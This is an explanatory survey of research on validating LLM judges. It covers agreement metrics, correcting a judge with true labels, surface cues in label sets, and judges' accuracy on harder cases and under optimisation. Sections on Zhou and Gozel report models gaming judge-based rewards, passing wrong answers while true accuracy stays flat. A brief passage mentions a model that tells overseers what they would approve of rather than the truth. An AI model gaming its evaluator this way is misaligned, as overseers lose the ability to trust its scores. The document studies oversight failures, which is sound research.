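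This case is less artificial than it sounds, because earlier work on image and text classifiers found that a better classifier tends to get right most of what a worse one gets right. To illustrate the effect, Dorner and colleagues took Claude Sonnet's answers to MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, and corrected more and more of its mistakes to create a series of fictional better models. They then graded these models using GPT-4's answers as the key. GPT-4 was right on 84% of the questions, but the resulting ranking was badly wrong. When they used Llama 3 70B (79% accurate) to grade ten leading models from 2024, the order changed a great deal but didn't fully reverse.

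Using the judge's own answers as the answer key can underestimate its accuracy, because a judge that reads another model's reasoning may accept a correct answer it wouldn't have found itself. The proposition doesn't establish how often this happens, so it has to be measured.

A judge with 60% accuracy can rank models better than one with 84%, because the pattern of errors can matter more than their number. In another test on MMLU, Dorner and colleagues simulated a judge that gave the correct label 60% of the time and otherwise picked a wrong one at random. It ranked the models almost perfectly. Random errors pull the scores closer together without changing their order, so a large enough sample can still separate the models.

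Proposition 2 covers the worst case. If agreement is r, the judge bias can be as large as 1 − r in either direction. At 90% agreement, the judge's errors might all be wrong answers that it passed, or all be right answers that it failed. It could give 80% to a model that deserves 70%, and 79% to one that deserves 89%. Without more information about the errors, a developer can safely rank only models whose true scores are more than 20 points apart. Leading models often differ by only one or two points, and ranking those safely would require agreement above 99% for each of them. Real judges usually make errors in both directions, so the bias will often be smaller, but the agreement score doesn't show by how much.

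### Correcting a judge with true labels

A developer can measure the judge's bias and subtract it. A statistical method called prediction-powered inference does this in four steps:

1. The judge grades a large random sample of the model's outputs. Suppose it passes 84% of 10,000.
2. Experts find the true labels for another 200 outputs, drawn at random from the same population. Suppose 154 are right, or 77%.
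3. The judge grades those 200 outputs as well. Suppose it passes 166, or 83%, which is 6 points too many.
4. The developer subtracts the 6 points from 84% and estimates that 78% of the model's outputs are right.

In symbols:

estimate = average of s̃ over the large sample + average of (s − s̃) over the labelled sample

This estimate is correct on average no matter how biased the judge is, and a good judge makes it more precise. Suppose the judge wrongly passed 18 of the 200 labelled outputs and wrongly failed 6. The standard error is then about 2.4 points, compared with 3.0 points using the 200 labels alone. Without the judge, the developer would need about 300 labels to get the same precision. A refined version of the method adjusts the weight given to the judge. In this example the best weight is about 0.7, which makes the result as precise as an estimate from about 330 labels alone.

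Dorner and colleagues ask how large this gain can be. They call it the sample efficiency factor, and prove that it is at most

1 / (1 − ρ²)

where ρ is the correlation between the judge's scores and the true scores. For two-way scores, no other unbiased method that treats the judge as a black box and uses the same random samples can do better. Their main theorem then says that ρ² is at most one half when the judge's agreement with the truth is 50% or more but no higher than the evaluated model's own accuracy. The gain is therefore at most a factor of two. A developer who would need 1,000 true labels without a judge needs at least 500 with one, even if the judge grades a million outputs.

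For example, suppose a model gets 90 of 100 answers right, and the judge makes ten mistakes in grading them. At best, the judge catches all ten wrong answers and also fails ten right ones. Half of the answers it fails are then right, so ρ² is 0.44 and the gain is a factor of 1.8. The gain is smaller if some of the judge's ten mistakes are wrong answers that it passed. If a judge is no more accurate than the model, it makes at least as many mistakes as the model does, and its mistakes obscure the failures that the developer wants to count.

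The limit is much tighter when the model is strictly better than the judge, as in the reversed-ranking example. The gain is then at most 1.125, so the developer would still need about 889 of the 1,000 labels.

High agreement doesn't guarantee any gain. Suppose a judge passes 90% of answers at random, and the model it grades is right 90% of the time. Agreement is 82% and the judge bias is zero, but the verdicts give no information about which answers are right. Dorner and colleagues suggest looking at balanced agreement, the average of p and q, which is 50% for this judge.

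Dorner and colleagues tested judges on MMLU and on the chatbot comparisons from Zheng and colleagues, where they took the experts' majority vote as the truth. Two-way verdicts gave a factor below the limit of two in every case except one, on MMLU, when leading models of 2024 graded the much weaker Llama 2 7B. They also had Llama 3.1 405B give probabilities to express its uncertainty. This raised the factor, but it stayed below two when Llama graded the stronger Claude 3.5. These models are old now, but the theorem doesn't depend on which models are compared.

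The limit is higher for a more accurate judge. If the judge makes only a tenth as many mistakes as the model it grades, the maximum factor rises from 2 to 20. A judge can be this accurate where checking an answer is much easier than producing it, or where developers have enough data to train a specialised judge. The theorem also applies to people, so if crowdworkers are less accurate than the model they grade, their labels save at most half of the experts' work.

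The correction works because the labelled outputs are a random sample of the outputs whose quality the developer wants to estimate. Suppose the judge overrates the model by 2 points on checkable cases and by 20 on uncheckable ones, but the experts label only the checkable cases. Subtracting 2 points would leave an error of 18 points on the uncheckable cases, and the developer couldn't detect it from the data. Labels for last year's model have a similar problem, because the new model may make different mistakes. The developer needs true labels from the same population the judge is grading, and experts can't provide them for uncheckable cases.

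If ordinary raters supply the labels, the method estimates what ordinary raters would say about the whole population, including their mistakes.

### When more than one verdict is reasonable

Raters can also disagree with a judge when neither has made a mistake. A rater who is asked whether a comment is toxic may think that both "yes" and "no" are reasonable, depending on the context, but most rating tasks force her to choose one. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) call this rating indeterminacy and propose asking raters for a "response set" containing every answer they consider reasonable.

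Suppose raters label 100 comments "yes" or "no" and consider both answers reasonable for 40 of them. When forced to choose, they answer "no" for all 40. Judge A also answers "no" for these but makes ten mistakes on the 60 clear cases. Judge B answers "yes" for all 40 and makes no mistakes on the clear cases. Judge A agrees with 90% of the raters' forced choices and Judge B with 60%. If we count either answer as correct on the 40 ambiguous comments, A still scores 90% but B scores 100%. A ranks higher on the usual measure because it resolves ambiguity the same way the raters do.

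An earlier version of the work, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025), tested this on a public dataset of online comments rated for toxicity. Five commercial models served as judges and were scored on how often they matched the human raters' decisions to allow or block a comment. Guerdan and colleagues reported that the standard approach could select a judge that performed 34% worse than the one their approach selected. The published version covers 11 rating tasks and 9 commercial models, and the largest loss it reports is 31%.

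The toxicity data contained only forced choices, so Guerdan and colleagues had to assume how often a rater who chose "not toxic" or "hard to say" would also have accepted "toxic". When they assumed 20% or less, the standard measure picked the best judge. When they assumed 30%, it picked Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which matched the human decisions on 55% of comments, while Mistral Small matched them on 84%. So the size of the loss depends on an assumption that the data can't test. Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced choices alone can't reveal all the answers a rater would accept unless the options cover every combination, for example by including a "maybe" for people who find both answers reasonable.

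In the simulations, the choice of judge depended more on how raters and judges resolved ambiguous cases than on outright rater error, even when raters made errors 30% of the time. The simulated judges didn't share those errors, so this result fits the agreement formula, in which independent rater errors lower every judge's score but don't change the judges' order. The result would be less reassuring for judges trained on the raters' mistakes.

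### How much of the answer a reader can get from surface form

A validation set may also reward a judge for something other than the quality the judge is supposed to grade. Psychologists use the term construct validity for whether an instrument measures what its users think it does. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined five public sets of labels that researchers use to validate judges. They built simple predictors that used only surface features of an answer, such as length, character patterns, punctuation, formatting and number of hedging words.

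Four of the five sets contain pairs of answers with a label for the better one. Guessing would match 50% of those labels.

| Label set | Where the labels come from | Labels matched using surface form alone |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | Human votes | 67.4% |
| RewardBench | How each pair was built | 62.4% |
| RewardBench 2 | How each pair was built | 62.4% |
| RM-Bench | How each pair was built | 54.7% |

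The fifth set, HelpSteer2, has ratings of single answers, so it has no comparable figure. Surface form predicted those ratings only slightly better than chance.

People agreed with each other 81% of the time on MT-Bench, the set of chatbot comparisons from Zheng and colleagues. If that figure holds for the pairs Chen and colleagues used, a surface predictor, which can't follow the content of an answer, comes within about 14 points of this human ceiling. Chen and colleagues define a label set's "validation power" as the gap between the human ceiling and the best surface predictor, corrected for chance. When validation power is close to zero, even very high agreement can't show that a judge has understood anything.

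Attempts to remove these cues can introduce others. According to Chen and colleagues, RewardBench constrained the length of the better answer in each pair to try to stop judges from gaining by preferring long answers. On the released data, a judge that always picked the shorter answer would be right 59.7% of the time. RM-Bench instead presents its answers in three styles, so style reveals little about which answer is better. This probably explains why its figure is the lowest.

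The 67.4% doesn't show that any particular judge relies on surface form. Nor does it show that the human votes are mistaken, because a longer answer may contain more useful detail. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether people on MT-Bench were partly voting for length. In the two comparisons they could make, a predictor fitted to one set did much worse on another, so much of what it learns is specific to a set. But their conclusion that high agreement "is therefore not evidence of valid evaluation" is too strong, because a judge with 85% agreement on MT-Bench has picked up something that these predictors missed, though that could be a subtler surface cue.

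A more direct test is to change an answer slightly and see whether the verdict changes when it should. Chen and colleagues did this with judges deciding whether a scientific claim goes further than its evidence. Some edits made the claim stronger or broader, for instance by deleting "may" or by changing "this basin" to "all basins". Others changed only the format, the tone or the order of clauses. Three people, working separately and without knowing which sentence had been edited, checked whether each edit changed how much was claimed. This check left 246 edits that should change the verdict and 96 that shouldn't.

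Each of the seven judges had a cut-off chosen so that it ignored at least 90% of the harmless edits. On average, the judges ignored 94.5% of those edits but responded to only 31.9% of the edits that mattered. The best, Claude Haiku 4.5, responded to 56.1%, and the worst, Llama 4 Scout, to 9.3%. Deleted hedges were the hardest to detect, with a detection rate of 21.0%. All seven judges are small or inexpensive models, so stronger ones may well do better. The test also covers only one kind of criterion.

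This weakness could easily go unnoticed in an ordinary validation set. If only 5% of the cases depend on a missing "may", a judge that gets all of them wrong loses just 5 percentage points of agreement. The same judge could be wrong much more often when a developer uses it to grade research papers, where overstated claims are common.

### What agreement is good for

Low agreement with good raters is strong evidence against a judge. Suppose that raters are 85% accurate and a judge agrees with them on only 60% of two-way cases. Whatever errors they share, the judge's accuracy can't exceed 75%, even if it is right every time the raters are wrong. A hundred labelled cases are usually enough to distinguish 60% agreement from 85%, so a developer with twenty candidate judges can discard the worst in an afternoon and have experts examine only the rest.

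High agreement is also informative when there is independent reason to think that the judge and the raters make different mistakes. The formula then gives an estimate of the judge's accuracy, which can be higher than the raters'. The developer needs evidence that the mistakes are independent, for example from experts who re-examine a sample of cases where the judge and raters agreed.

Sometimes a developer wants to know what people think. A company may want to predict which of two replies its customers will prefer, and a website may want to know whether its readers would find a comment offensive. The raters' verdicts are then the truth by definition, and a judge that predicts approval is what the developer needs. Zheng and colleagues defended this use. The raters still have to represent the people whose opinion matters, and the judge should reproduce the spread of their views where they disagree.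 A developer who wants to rank systems also has to check that the judge doesn't favour one of them, because the results on judge bias apply when the true score is a human vote.

Agreement also works well when people can be nearly certain of the right answer, as when they check a sum or compare a quotation with its source. The raters are then almost always right, so the agreement score is close to the judge's accuracy on cases like those in the sample.

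## Whether a judge's accuracy carries over to harder cases

A judge often has to grade cases harder than any in its validation sample. Experiments can show whether its accuracy holds up there, at least as far as known answers reach. The usual design has four steps:

1. Researchers collect problems that range from easy to hard, all with known answers.
2. Several models respond to the problems, and the researchers use the known answers to mark each response right or wrong.
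3. The judge grades the same responses without seeing the known answers.
4. The researchers compare the judge's accuracy on the hard problems with its accuracy on the easy ones.

Mathematics competition problems suit this design. Most raters couldn't check without help whether a solution is right, but the researchers have the published answer.

Raw accuracy can mislead when comparing a judge's performance on easier and harder problems, because a judge that rejects every response will look accurate on problems that most models get wrong. Balanced accuracy, which Dorner and colleagues call balanced agreement, avoids this by averaging the judge's accuracy on correct responses and its accuracy on incorrect ones.

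### Questions the judge cannot answer

*No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) tested judges on 1,200 responses that six models gave to 200 questions. Forty questions came from the mathematics and reasoning parts of MT-Bench, the chatbot test by Zheng and colleagues, and experts wrote the other 160 about business and finance. Three analysts with finance degrees marked each response against a correct answer. Five of the six models also served as judges, so the researchers knew which questions each judge had itself answered correctly.

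In one version of the test, the judge saw a right and a wrong response to the same question and had to pick the right one. The table gives the kappa between OpenAI's GPT-4o and the analysts.

| Reference answer given to GPT-4o | Questions GPT-4o had answered correctly | Questions GPT-4o had answered wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.51 | 0.28 |
| Its own answer | 0.78 | 0.14 |
| An expert's answer | 0.86 | 0.80 |

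The last row works as a control. When given the expert's answer, GPT-4o graded the second group of questions nearly as well as the first, so most of its trouble with them came from not knowing the answer. Some may also have come from self-preference, because GPT-4o was grading some of its own wrong answers, and the judges in this study passed their own wrong answers more often than other models' wrong answers. With its own answers as references, GPT-4o had a kappa of 0.64 across all the pairs, and that overall score doesn't show that it was close to guessing on part of them.

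A good reference answer can make up for a weaker judge. When grading single responses, the small model Qwen 2.5 7B reached a kappa of 0.63 using the experts' answers as references, while GPT-4o reached 0.48 with no reference and 0.52 with its own answers. On pairs, Qwen reached 0.56 with the experts' answers and GPT-4o reached 0.47 with no reference, though the margins of error overlap. With its own answers, GPT-4o reached 0.64 on pairs, higher than Qwen. Krumdick and colleagues state in their abstract that the weaker judge with better references does better, but when GPT-4o uses its own answers as references, this is true only for single responses.

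A wrong reference can be worse than none. On questions GPT-4o could answer, kappa was 0.46 without a reference and 0.21 with one that the researchers had deliberately made wrong. An unrelated reference did no harm. GPT-4o's own answers worked about as well as the experts' once people had confirmed that they were right. An expert can therefore save time by checking a model's answer instead of writing one, but someone still has to be able to check it. GPT-4 wrote MT-Bench's original references, and Krumdick and colleagues found that 15 of the 40 they examined were wrong or inconsistent, including one that gave the area of a triangle as 0 instead of 3.

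### Harder problems and more capable authors

A case can be harder because the problem is harder or because a more capable model wrote the response and made a subtler mistake. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) separated these two causes. The study used 2,347 mathematics problems, 1,196 knowledge questions and 901 reasoning questions, and had 15 models both answer them and judge the answers. Each model tried every problem 64 times. The study defined a problem's difficulty by how often the 15 models solved it, and sorted the problems into four equal-sized groups.

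As problems got harder, judges accepted fewer of the correct responses, but their rejection of wrong responses showed no clear trend. The judges' written reasoning suggests that they reject correct responses because they tend to solve the problem themselves and compare the response with their own solution, which is sometimes wrong. In a hard group of problems, the judge's own solution contained a mistake in 39.1% of the cases where a judge rejected a correct response.

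Judges accepted most right responses whichever model wrote them, but they rejected a much smaller share of the wrong responses from strong models than from weak ones. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong responses from Llama-3.1-8B and only 17% of those from Qwen3-32B. Zhou and colleagues found that weaker models more often made visible errors, such as contradicting themselves. A stronger model could make one mistake early on and then reason consistently from it, so none of the later steps looked wrong.

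Suppose this judge accepts 95% of right responses from either model, and half of each model's responses are right. A response the judge accepts then has about a 75% chance of being right if the weaker model wrote it, but only 53% if the stronger model did. A developer who validated the judge on the weaker model's answers would learn very little about its verdicts on the stronger model's. Dorner and colleagues proved a limit on how many labels a judge can save when it is no better than the model it grades, and these results show one way a judge can fall behind that model.

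How much a more capable judge helps depends on the problem. On problems of medium difficulty, judging accuracy rose steadily with the judge's own ability to solve problems, with a correlation above 0.9. On hard mathematics problems, it levelled off at a balanced accuracy of about 65%. On hard knowledge questions it barely rose, and on hard reasoning questions the judges did worse than chance. Replacing Qwen2.5-7B with GPT-4o as the judge helped little on the hardest problems or on answers written by the strongest models.

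Newer models would probably level off later, on problems that these models couldn't solve. Zhou and colleagues repeated parts of the experiment with models that reason at length and with the much larger Qwen3-235B. Wrong responses written by strong models were still the hardest to catch, though longer reasoning improved the judging and changed how the rejection rate varied with difficulty.

### Judges trained on older models' answers

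Some developers fine-tune a model specifically to judge, using responses from whatever models exist at the time. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, tested how accurately such judges assess responses from newer models. They used a set of 40,000 olympiad-style mathematics problems and split the models that answered them into two groups. The older, weaker models solved 17% to 26% of the problems on a single try, and the newer, stronger ones solved 42% to 50%. Each test pair contained a right and a wrong response from the same model. The researchers fine-tuned each of three base models in three ways, and counted a verdict as accurate only if the judge picked the right response in both orders.

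All nine judges trained on weak models' responses were less accurate on strong models' responses. Eight of the nine judges trained on strong models' responses were also less accurate on weak models' responses. Part of the loss must therefore come from judging a kind of response that wasn't in the training data. For the judges trained on weak models' responses, some of the loss could also come from strong models' mistakes being harder for any judge to catch, as in the experiment by Zhou and colleagues.

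Retraining judges on the strong models' responses improved their accuracy on those responses in every setting. The largest judge gained 7.6 percentage points with one training method, but the gains were minimal with another. So a judge trained on older answers kept most of its accuracy, and retraining with new labels recovered some of the rest. Singh and colleagues could supply those labels because they had an answer key for every problem. Nearly all the judges also did worse on questions absent from their training, even when the same models had written the responses. A judge validated on questions it has already seen may therefore look more accurate than it will be in use.

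### A test on scientific work

Much of the work that developers would like judges to grade has no short answer that a program can compare with a key, as competition problems do. In *Neurodata Without Boredom*, Zhang and Branson (2026) had the coding agents Claude Code and Codex convert data from eight published studies of mouse brains to a common format. The work involves many small decisions, such as which trials to leave out, and a mistake can be hard to spot. In one run, an agent averaged the brain signals over intervals so long that much of the activity disappeared, yet the usual performance measure went up.

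The researchers wrote their own solution for each study. Two people then used these solutions to rate 1,236 of the agents' decisions on a five-point scale, and their ratings correlated at 0.61. When judges had only the published paper, its code and a task description, their ratings correlated with the people's at about 0.25. Adding the researchers' solutions raised this to about 0.50.

The first person marked 159 of the decisions as mistaken or worrying and 1,077 as acceptable. The table compares everyone else's verdicts with the first person's. The raw agreement percentages can be calculated from the counts.

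| Rater | Mistakes caught, of 159 | False alarms, of 1,077 | Raw agreement | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second person | 95 | 59 | 90% | 77% |
| Claude, no reference | 45 | 87 | 84% | 60% |
| Codex, no reference | 89 | 234 | 75% | 67% |
| Claude, with reference | 114 | 219 | 79% | 76% |
| Codex, with reference | 137 | 332 | 71% | 77% |

A developer who chose a judge by raw agreement would choose the wrong one here. Raw agreement is highest for the Claude judge without a reference, which missed 114 of the 159 mistakes. A judge that accepted every decision would have even higher raw agreement, at 87%. Balanced accuracy shows how much the reference helped, although the judges that had it also raised many false alarms, often because an acceptable solution differed superficially from the reference.

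The comparison with the second person is a little unfair to the judges without a reference, since both people had the researchers' solutions. A neuroscientist without them might also have missed many mistakes. The experiment also has no easy condition, so it measures how accurate judges are on this kind of work, but not how much their accuracy drops from easier work. A laboratory converting a dataset for the first time would have no reference solution to give a judge, so the judges' accuracy without one is the figure that matters to it.

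### When a model trains against the judge

In the experiments so far, the responses were not optimised to score well with the judge. When a developer trains a model on a judge's verdicts or uses them to select outputs, Goodhart's law applies, and the verdicts become a less reliable measure of quality because they are now the target.

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026; not the lead author of *Variation in Verification*) measured this in a simple setting. The model Qwen3-4B answered grade-school mathematics problems and then judged its own answers without a reference. Training rewarded it for answers like those it had accepted and penalised answers like those it had rejected. Zhou used the true answers only to measure the result.

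After two rounds of training with the judge as the reward, the judge's pass rate on 1,319 test problems had risen from 72% to 94%, while true accuracy stayed at about 20%. The share of wrong answers the judge accepted rose from 65% to 91%. In a control run, Zhou instead rewarded the model for matching the true answer. Accuracy improved by about 3 percentage points and the judge's pass rate no longer rose faster than accuracy, so the inflation came from using the judge as the reward. Judges from other model families, which had no part in the training, also accepted a larger share of the new wrong answers than of the old ones.

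These results come from an unusual setup. Zhou made the model answer in a rigid format and suppressed its reasoning, which lowered its accuracy and left many wrong answers for training to act on. The judge was also poor from the start. It accepted 96% of right answers but rejected only 35% of wrong ones, a balanced accuracy of 66%, so testing it on these answers would have given a developer reason to distrust it. But the developer might well have tested it on easier ones. If a model is right 90% of the time, a judge with those same rates agrees with the answer key on about 90% of cases.

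Zhou also shows that the difference between the judge's pass rate and the true accuracy, which Dorner and colleagues call judge bias, can't exceed the share of answers the model gets wrong. With accuracy at about 20%, the limit is about 80 percentage points, and the model came within about 6 points of it. When Zhou let the model reason before answering, its accuracy was 84% before training on a variant of the problems, so the limit was 16 points, and the observed difference was 9. The difference was smaller because the model gave fewer wrong answers, but the judge still accepted 54% of them.

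The effect also appears outside grade-school mathematics. Zhou had a small model write 16 programs for each of 120 recent coding problems, with reasoning allowed, and selected the one that the same model, acting as judge, rated highest. With only one program per problem, the share of programs the judge passed was 20 percentage points higher than the share that passed hidden tests. With the best of 16, the gap was 59 points, while the share that passed the tests rose only from 27% to 29%. The training result is less consistent. When Zhou repeated the self-training with Google's Gemma-3-12B, the inflation appeared in three of five runs.

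### Making the judge answer first

The judge in Zhou's main experiment could solve 93% of the grade-school problems when asked directly, but its verdicts didn't reflect that ability. GPT-4 showed the same weakness in 2023, when it accepted wrong answers to problems it could solve. These failures differ from the ones Krumdick and colleagues found, because these judges had the ability to solve the problems.

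Zhou's remedy is to have the judge write down its own answer before it uses the one it is grading, and to accept only a match. A wrong answer can then pass only if the judge independently makes the same mistake, so the share of wrong answers it accepts can't exceed its own error rate, which is 7% for a judge that solves 93% of the problems. In the experiment, the judge accepted 1.2% of wrong answers, compared with 71.9% when it was told to recompute the answer while looking at the one it was grading. When the judge had to solve each problem without seeing the model's answer, and a match served as the training reward, it accepted none of about 380 wrong answers across three runs.

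This protection depends on whether the judge can solve the problem itself. In the coding experiment, answering first reduced the inflation from 38 points to 23 for an 8-billion-parameter judge, but slightly increased it for a 1.7-billion-parameter judge, whose own programs were mostly wrong.

Gozel (2026), in *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, examined what happens when a strong judge makes the same mistake it should catch. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote solutions to small Python tasks over 12 rounds, eight per round. Half of each solution's score came from tests and half from a judge, Claude Opus 4.8, with a standard published prompt. The two highest-scoring solutions seeded the next round. Separate hidden tests, which did not affect selection, measured whether each solution was correct.

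One task was to merge number ranges that overlap or touch. In two runs with Opus 4.8 as judge, 90 and 93 of the 96 solutions scored highly but failed the hidden tests. They merged the range from 1 to 2 with the range from 3 to 4, which don't touch. Opus found the line responsible, described correctly what it did and cited it as a reason for a perfect score. With the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 as judge, only 4 of 96 solutions scored highly but failed for this reason. Haiku probably judged better because it could solve the task more reliably. When Gozel asked each judge to solve it three times, Haiku succeeded every time and Opus only once.

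Making Opus answer first reduced the number of wrong solutions with high scores to zero in both runs. This may have involved some luck, since a judge that solves a task one time in three could easily have committed to a wrong answer. That happened on a second task, interpreting written durations, where Opus's own solution accepted badly formed inputs. The number of wrong solutions with high scores rose from 37 and 41 under the standard prompt to 50 and 75. In one of those runs, the solutions ended up passing exactly the same share of hidden tests as Opus's own solution, while receiving a near-perfect average score.

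Gozel used only four tasks, and on two of them Sonnet wrote correct code from the first round, so the judge had no errors to miss. The results are therefore weak evidence of how common the problem is. They do show that a more capable judge isn't always safer, and that having a judge attempt the task, which costs a few pence, can reveal a weakness in advance. Gozel also checked 24 default judge prompts from eight evaluation frameworks and found none that makes the judge answer first. Nine have it work through the problem with the response already in view, as Zhou's judge did when it accepted 71.9% of wrong answers.

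### Learning more than the supervisor knows

Two lines of research give more reason to expect a judge to do well on cases its supervisors cannot check. In weak-to-strong generalisation, researchers train a strong model on labels from a weaker one to simulate people supervising a system more capable than themselves. In easy-to-hard generalisation, they train a model on easy tasks and test it on hard ones.

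In the best-known early result, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-4 on labels from a model about as capable as GPT-2. When the training also encouraged GPT-4 to keep its own confident answers, it performed close to GPT-3.5's level on language tasks, far above the weaker model, even though much of the training still rewarded copying that model's mistakes. Sun, Yu and colleagues tested judges directly in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024). They trained judges on the easier levels of a set of mathematics problems, and using those judges to choose among solutions to the hardest levels improved the results.

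A plausible explanation is that a strong model has already learned in training to distinguish right answers from wrong ones, and even poor labels are enough to show that this is the distinction wanted. If so, a judge validated by ordinary raters could stay accurate on cases much too hard for those raters. The agreement score alone can't provide this reason to trust the judge on harder cases.

In the same study, however, Burns and colleagues had much less success predicting which of two chatbot replies people would prefer, which was the task closest to judging. How well the student does should also depend on whether the teacher's mistakes follow a pattern that the student can learn, as with human raters.

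The newer experiments on judges support a limited version of the optimistic view. Singh and colleagues found that judges trained on weak models' responses lost some accuracy on strong models' responses, but fresh labels gained them 7.6 points in one of the better cases, so most of what they had learned still applied. Zhou and colleagues found no steady decline in how often judges rejected wrong responses as problems got harder. Their results with the answer-first method also show that a judge can withstand training pressure on problems it can solve. This evidence suggests that a judge's accuracy carries over best to problems within its own ability, which can include problems its human raters couldn't check.

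### Every hard case had an answer

In all these experiments, the researchers could get the right answer from an expert, a published key or a set of tests, even though the cases were too hard for the judge or for an ordinary rater. The experiments can therefore show that a judge validated by one group stays accurate on cases that only a better-informed group can check. If ordinary raters approve a judge and it then proves accurate on problems that need a finance expert, we have good reason to trust it on similar problems where no expert is available.

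Estimating a judge's accuracy on problems that experts cannot check means extrapolating from problems they can. Suppose a judge is right on 95% of school-level problems, 90% of undergraduate ones and 85% of graduate ones. A straight line predicts 80% for the next level up. But the judge may be unable to solve problems at that level, in which case its accuracy could fall to 50%. Both predictions fit the three measurements. Zhou and colleagues found that judging performance rises steadily with ability on medium problems but flattens on hard ones, so assuming a straight line is risky. The measurements are also imprecise. If the graduate-level figure comes from 100 cases, the true rate could be from about 77% to 91%.

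Cases with known answers may also differ from other cases in ways besides difficulty. Researchers favour problems with a single short answer because these are easy to mark. The open problems that developers most want a judge to grade may require long arguments, new concepts or choices between several defensible methods. The neuroscience results suggest that judges have difficulty grading such work even when experts can determine the right answer. Published answers may also have been in a judge's training data. Writing new problems, as Krumdick and colleagues did, reduces that risk, but people can write a reliable answer key only if they can solve the problems or establish the answers some other way.

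## Consistency and agreement among judges as evidence

Some tests of a judge need no answer key. Researchers can look for verdicts that contradict each other, or have several judges grade the same cases and compare the results. If such tests could establish a judge's accuracy, they would work even on problems no expert can solve.

### Contradictions prove mistakes

Suppose a judge prefers answer A to answer B, B to C, and C to A. If the answers have a true order of quality, at least one of these verdicts must be wrong, and we can see that without knowing the order.

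Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, turned this idea into a general test. They start from a rule about how the true answers to related questions must fit together, then search for questions on which a model's answers break that rule. For example, a team can't win the World Cup without surviving the group stage. A model that gives a team a 50% chance of winning but a 40% chance of surviving that stage has made at least one bad forecast, though the test doesn't show which.

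"Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks" tests Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays chess far better than any person. People can't tell whether its evaluation of a difficult position is right, but even a beginner can see that rotating a board with no pawns and no castling doesn't change who is winning. Leela scores positions from −1 (a loss) to 1 (a win). In 200,000 random positions of this kind, rotating or mirroring the board changed the score by more than 0.05 in 20.2% and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%. In a position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning, which fell to 0% after Black played the move Leela had recommended. Letting the program search eight times as many positions reduced the number of failures only by a factor of 3 to 6.6.

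Consistency checks can put a lower limit on a model judge's error rate. When Zheng and colleagues swapped the order of two similar answers, GPT-4's verdict changed in 35% of cases. If each pair has one right verdict, at least one of the two verdicts was wrong in each of those cases, so at least 17.5% of all verdicts were wrong. The true figure could be much higher, because the check misses any mistake the judge makes in both orders.

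### Consistent and wrong

Passing a consistency check is much weaker evidence than failing one. A judge that always prefers the longer answer gives the same verdict whichever answer comes first, and it never prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. A chess program that called every position a draw would pass all the chess checks that Fluri and colleagues used.

Passing a consistency check can be weak evidence that a judge tracks the truth. If a truth-tracking judge would pass 95% of the time and an approval-predicting judge 90% of the time, then by Bayes' rule a pass moves the odds in favor of the truth-tracking judge from 1:1 to only about 1.06:1. An approval-predicting judge could easily pass that often, because people's mistakes can be consistent too. Raters who mistake confident prose for accuracy will rank answers by confidence, and that ranking contains no contradictions. Similarly, the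 human simulator in the vault would report that a stolen diamond was safe however anyone phrased the question.

Fluri and colleagues mention the assumption that consistency is easier for a model that tells the truth. A model that makes up each answer separately would plausibly have trouble staying consistent, but one that works from a coherent false picture would not.

A consistency check is more informative when people would fail it. Many people find a treatment more attractive when they hear that 90% of patients survive than when they hear that 10% die. A judge that predicts their approval should therefore score the same medical advice differently under the two wordings, while a judge that tracks the truth should not. Researchers can run this test without knowing whether the advice is good. But a pass rules out only a judge that copies this particular bias. Training a judge to pass may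 also remove contradictions without removing mistakes, since the judge can make two conflicting verdicts match by changing the correct one.

### Estimating accuracy from agreement

When two judges disagree about a question with one right answer, at least one of them is wrong. Statisticians can also estimate each judge's accuracy from the pattern of agreement. Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published the best-known method in 1979, for cases where several doctors record different answers about the same patient. It assumes that the judges' errors are independent given the truth, meaning that once we know the right answer to a case, learning that one judge got it wrong doesn't make it any more or less likely that another did.

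A simple version needs three judges, each as accurate on right outputs as on wrong ones. For two judges with accuracies p and q, the earlier formula for agreement, a = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q), can be rearranged as:

2a − 1 = (2p − 1)(2q − 1)

Three judges form three pairs, which give three equations for three unknown accuracies. For judge A, the solution is:

(2p_A − 1)² = (2a_AB − 1)(2a_AC − 1) / (2a_BC − 1)

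Suppose A and B agree on 74% of cases, A and C on 66%, and B and C on 62%. The right-hand side is 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64, so 2p_A − 1 is 0.8 and A is 90% accurate. The same calculation gives 80% for B and 70% for C, and none of the three estimates requires knowing the correct answer to any case.

The full method lets a judge have different error rates on right and wrong outputs. As *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) describes, it alternates between estimating the answers and estimating the judges:

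1. Make a first guess at the answer to each case, for example by majority vote.
2. Treat the guesses as true and work out each judge's error rates.
3. Use those rates to recalculate how probable each answer is, giving more weight to judges that seem more accurate.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates stop changing.

That study had only two model judges, too few for their votes alone to determine the error rates, and it used 400 human labels to start the process.

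S. L. Hui and Stephen Walter showed in 1980 how to estimate the error rates of two diagnostic tests without knowing who has the disease. Both tests are applied to two populations with different rates of disease. This gives six independent numbers, enough to find six unknowns: the two disease rates and two error rates for each test. The method assumes that each test has the same error rates in both populations. For model judges, the two populations might be responses from a weak model and a strong one, but Zhou and colleagues found that judges miss far more of the strong model's mistakes.

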